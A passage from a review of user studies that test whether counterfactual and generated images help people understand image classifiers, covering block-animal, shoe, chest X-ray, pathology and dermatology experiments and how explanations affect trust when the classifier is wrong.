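The overall difference between counterfactual images and the grid could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Counterfactual images helped people recognise the importance of legs and colour, but made them more likely to be wrong about the background. The researchers had not planned these comparisons of single properties, which are therefore weaker evidence than the overall result.

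The error about the background arose because its colour changed slightly in the counterfactual images, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. Twenty-one participants noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. A translator that slightly alters the lighting along with the intended attribute could cause the same mistake.

Many participants also expected a relevant property to separate the classes in every picture. They ruled out colour because they saw some blue Stretchies, although colour did influence the classifier. Giving a flip rate with the pictures might help, because it shows that a property can matter in some images and not in others.

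Sixt and colleagues conclude that researchers should test any explanation method with users and compare it with simply looking at images and the classifier's answers. They estimate that a study comparing one method with their grid would cost about £1,400.

### Counterfactual images against no explanation

Members of the GANterfactual team later ran a study with a control group, which their first study lacked. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) asked 131 people aged 18 to 29 to predict whether a classifier would call a shoe an ankle boot or a sneaker. The control group saw only the shoe, while a second group also saw a counterfactual image made by a GAN. A third group saw an "alterfactual" image, which changes as much as possible without affecting the classifier's decision, and a fourth saw both kinds. As in the X-ray study, the classifier had misclassified half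 of the test images.

Counterfactual images alone didn't significantly improve participants' predictions over no explanation (d = 0.28, p = 0.26), but with about 33 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Alterfactual images did improve predictions (d = 0.79), as did both kinds together (d = 0.97). Seeing that a shoe's colour and pattern can change without affecting the classifier's output seems to help people rule out irrelevant features. An attribute translator can provide similar images, since some of its edits will leave the output almost unchanged.

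The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they judged the relevance of four features, such as the presence of a boot shaft. Participants without explanations already recognised the relevant features well, probably because they knew what distinguishes boots from sneakers. Satisfaction was also about the same for all three types of explanation, at 3.54 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, so a satisfaction survey alone wouldn't have shown that some types improved predictions more than others.

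### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference between these studies' results. GANterfactual did well against heat maps, which can be weak baselines. In Sixt and colleagues' study, participants shown highlighted concepts did worse than chance, so an explanation that beats highlighted regions may still be no better than a grid of examples or no explanation.

The task matters too. Most lay people don't know what pneumonia looks like in an X-ray, so a picture of clouded lungs can teach them something new. They already have a good idea of the relevant features of shoes. The grid of block animals let participants compare many pictures and work out the features themselves. This could be much harder with X-rays, which differ between patients in many ways unrelated to the disease.

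The size of the changes may also have mattered. Like the translated X-rays, the counterfactual shoes revealed the classifier's answer because they were changed towards the opposite class. But the generator had learnt to keep them very similar to the originals, so participants may not have noticed this, whereas GANterfactual's exaggerated changes were easier to read.

The studies also gave participants different tasks. In both studies by the GANterfactual team, participants predicted the classifier's answer while looking at the explanation for it, while Sixt and colleagues asked participants which properties mattered to the classifier. The second task is closer to checking a classifier for bias. The best comparison would use a classifier whose features are known and give the same task to four groups, each shown either translated images, heat maps, a grid of examples or no explanation.

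### What recent studies with medical images measure

Medical training changes what people can see in an image, so results from lay participants may not apply to doctors. But recent studies of generated medical images have mostly not measured how well people understand a classifier. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 medical students and 16 doctors. Participants saw a real X-ray and two generated versions of it, and chose the version that showed a given condition, such as pneumonia or healthy lungs.

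Participants scored 67.0% on a sliding scale that gave partial credit for uncertain answers. Their average confidence was fairly high, at 4.68 out of 6, but more confident participants weren't significantly more accurate. In a separate task, participants diagnosed real images more accurately than generated ones. There was no classifier to explain, so the study concerns the use of such images in teaching. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) also reports that generated images helped people tell similar categories apart, including retinal diseases. However, a classifier may recognise a disease by signs other than the ones people learn from these images.

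*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* addresses the question more directly. Three pathologists looked at tissue images that changed step by step from one class to another, and used a prepared list to mark the features they saw in the first and last images. Like the skin-cancer audit, this shows whether experts can name the changes, but not whether they could then predict the classifier's answers or notice its mistakes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, from September 2026, leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing.

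### Trust in a classifier that is wrong

Explanations often increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review of earlier research, reports a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. But trust is a benefit only when it is justified. Participants in the GANterfactual study trusted the classifier more with translated X-rays than with LRP maps, although it was wrong about half of the X-rays they saw. They were told the classifier's answer but not the correct diagnosis, so they had little basis for judging its reliability. Participants with LIME maps trusted it about as much as those with translated X-rays, despite understanding it less well, and Mertes and colleagues note that this trust may not have been justified.

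A better test measures trust separately for correct and incorrect answers. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) did this with two radiologists and 240 chest X-rays in which a classifier had detected a disease or other abnormality. Half of the detections were false. The radiologists rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 5, once with heat maps and once with a short animation in which an autoencoder removed the features behind the prediction. The animations raised confidence in correct detections by 0.15 points (p = 0.01) but did not significantly change confidence in false ones (+0.04, p = 0.57).

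The animations therefore didn't noticeably change how much the radiologists trusted false detections, though they helped in some cases. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a later account of the same experiment, describes how the classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass. The animation shrank the port, which made the mistake obvious. For masses, the radiologists' confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct detections and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The experiment had only two readers, so other radiologists might respond differently.

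A much larger study shows how a persuasive explanation can do harm, though it didn't test counterfactual images. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with and without help from a classifier that classified 10 of every 12 images correctly. The table shows how the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

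| Explanation | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text explanations helped most when the classifier was right and hurt most when it was wrong. If these effects held, the text explanations would lower overall accuracy when the classifier was wrong on more than about 39% of images. In another, harder task, 153 primary care doctors benefited from the help whether or not the classifier was right. But both lay people and doctors did worse on images the classifier got wrong if they saw its answer before making their own judgement.

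A realistic generated image of a diseased lung could make a wrong diagnosis look plausible. The images themselves can also be wrong. Medical experts who used *MiMICRI*, a tool that recombines parts of heart scans, found some of its counterfactual images anatomically implausible. Its developers warn that explanations can be another source of error.

Understanding a classifier's faults doesn't always make people more cautious. In pilot studies for the block-animal experiment, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.
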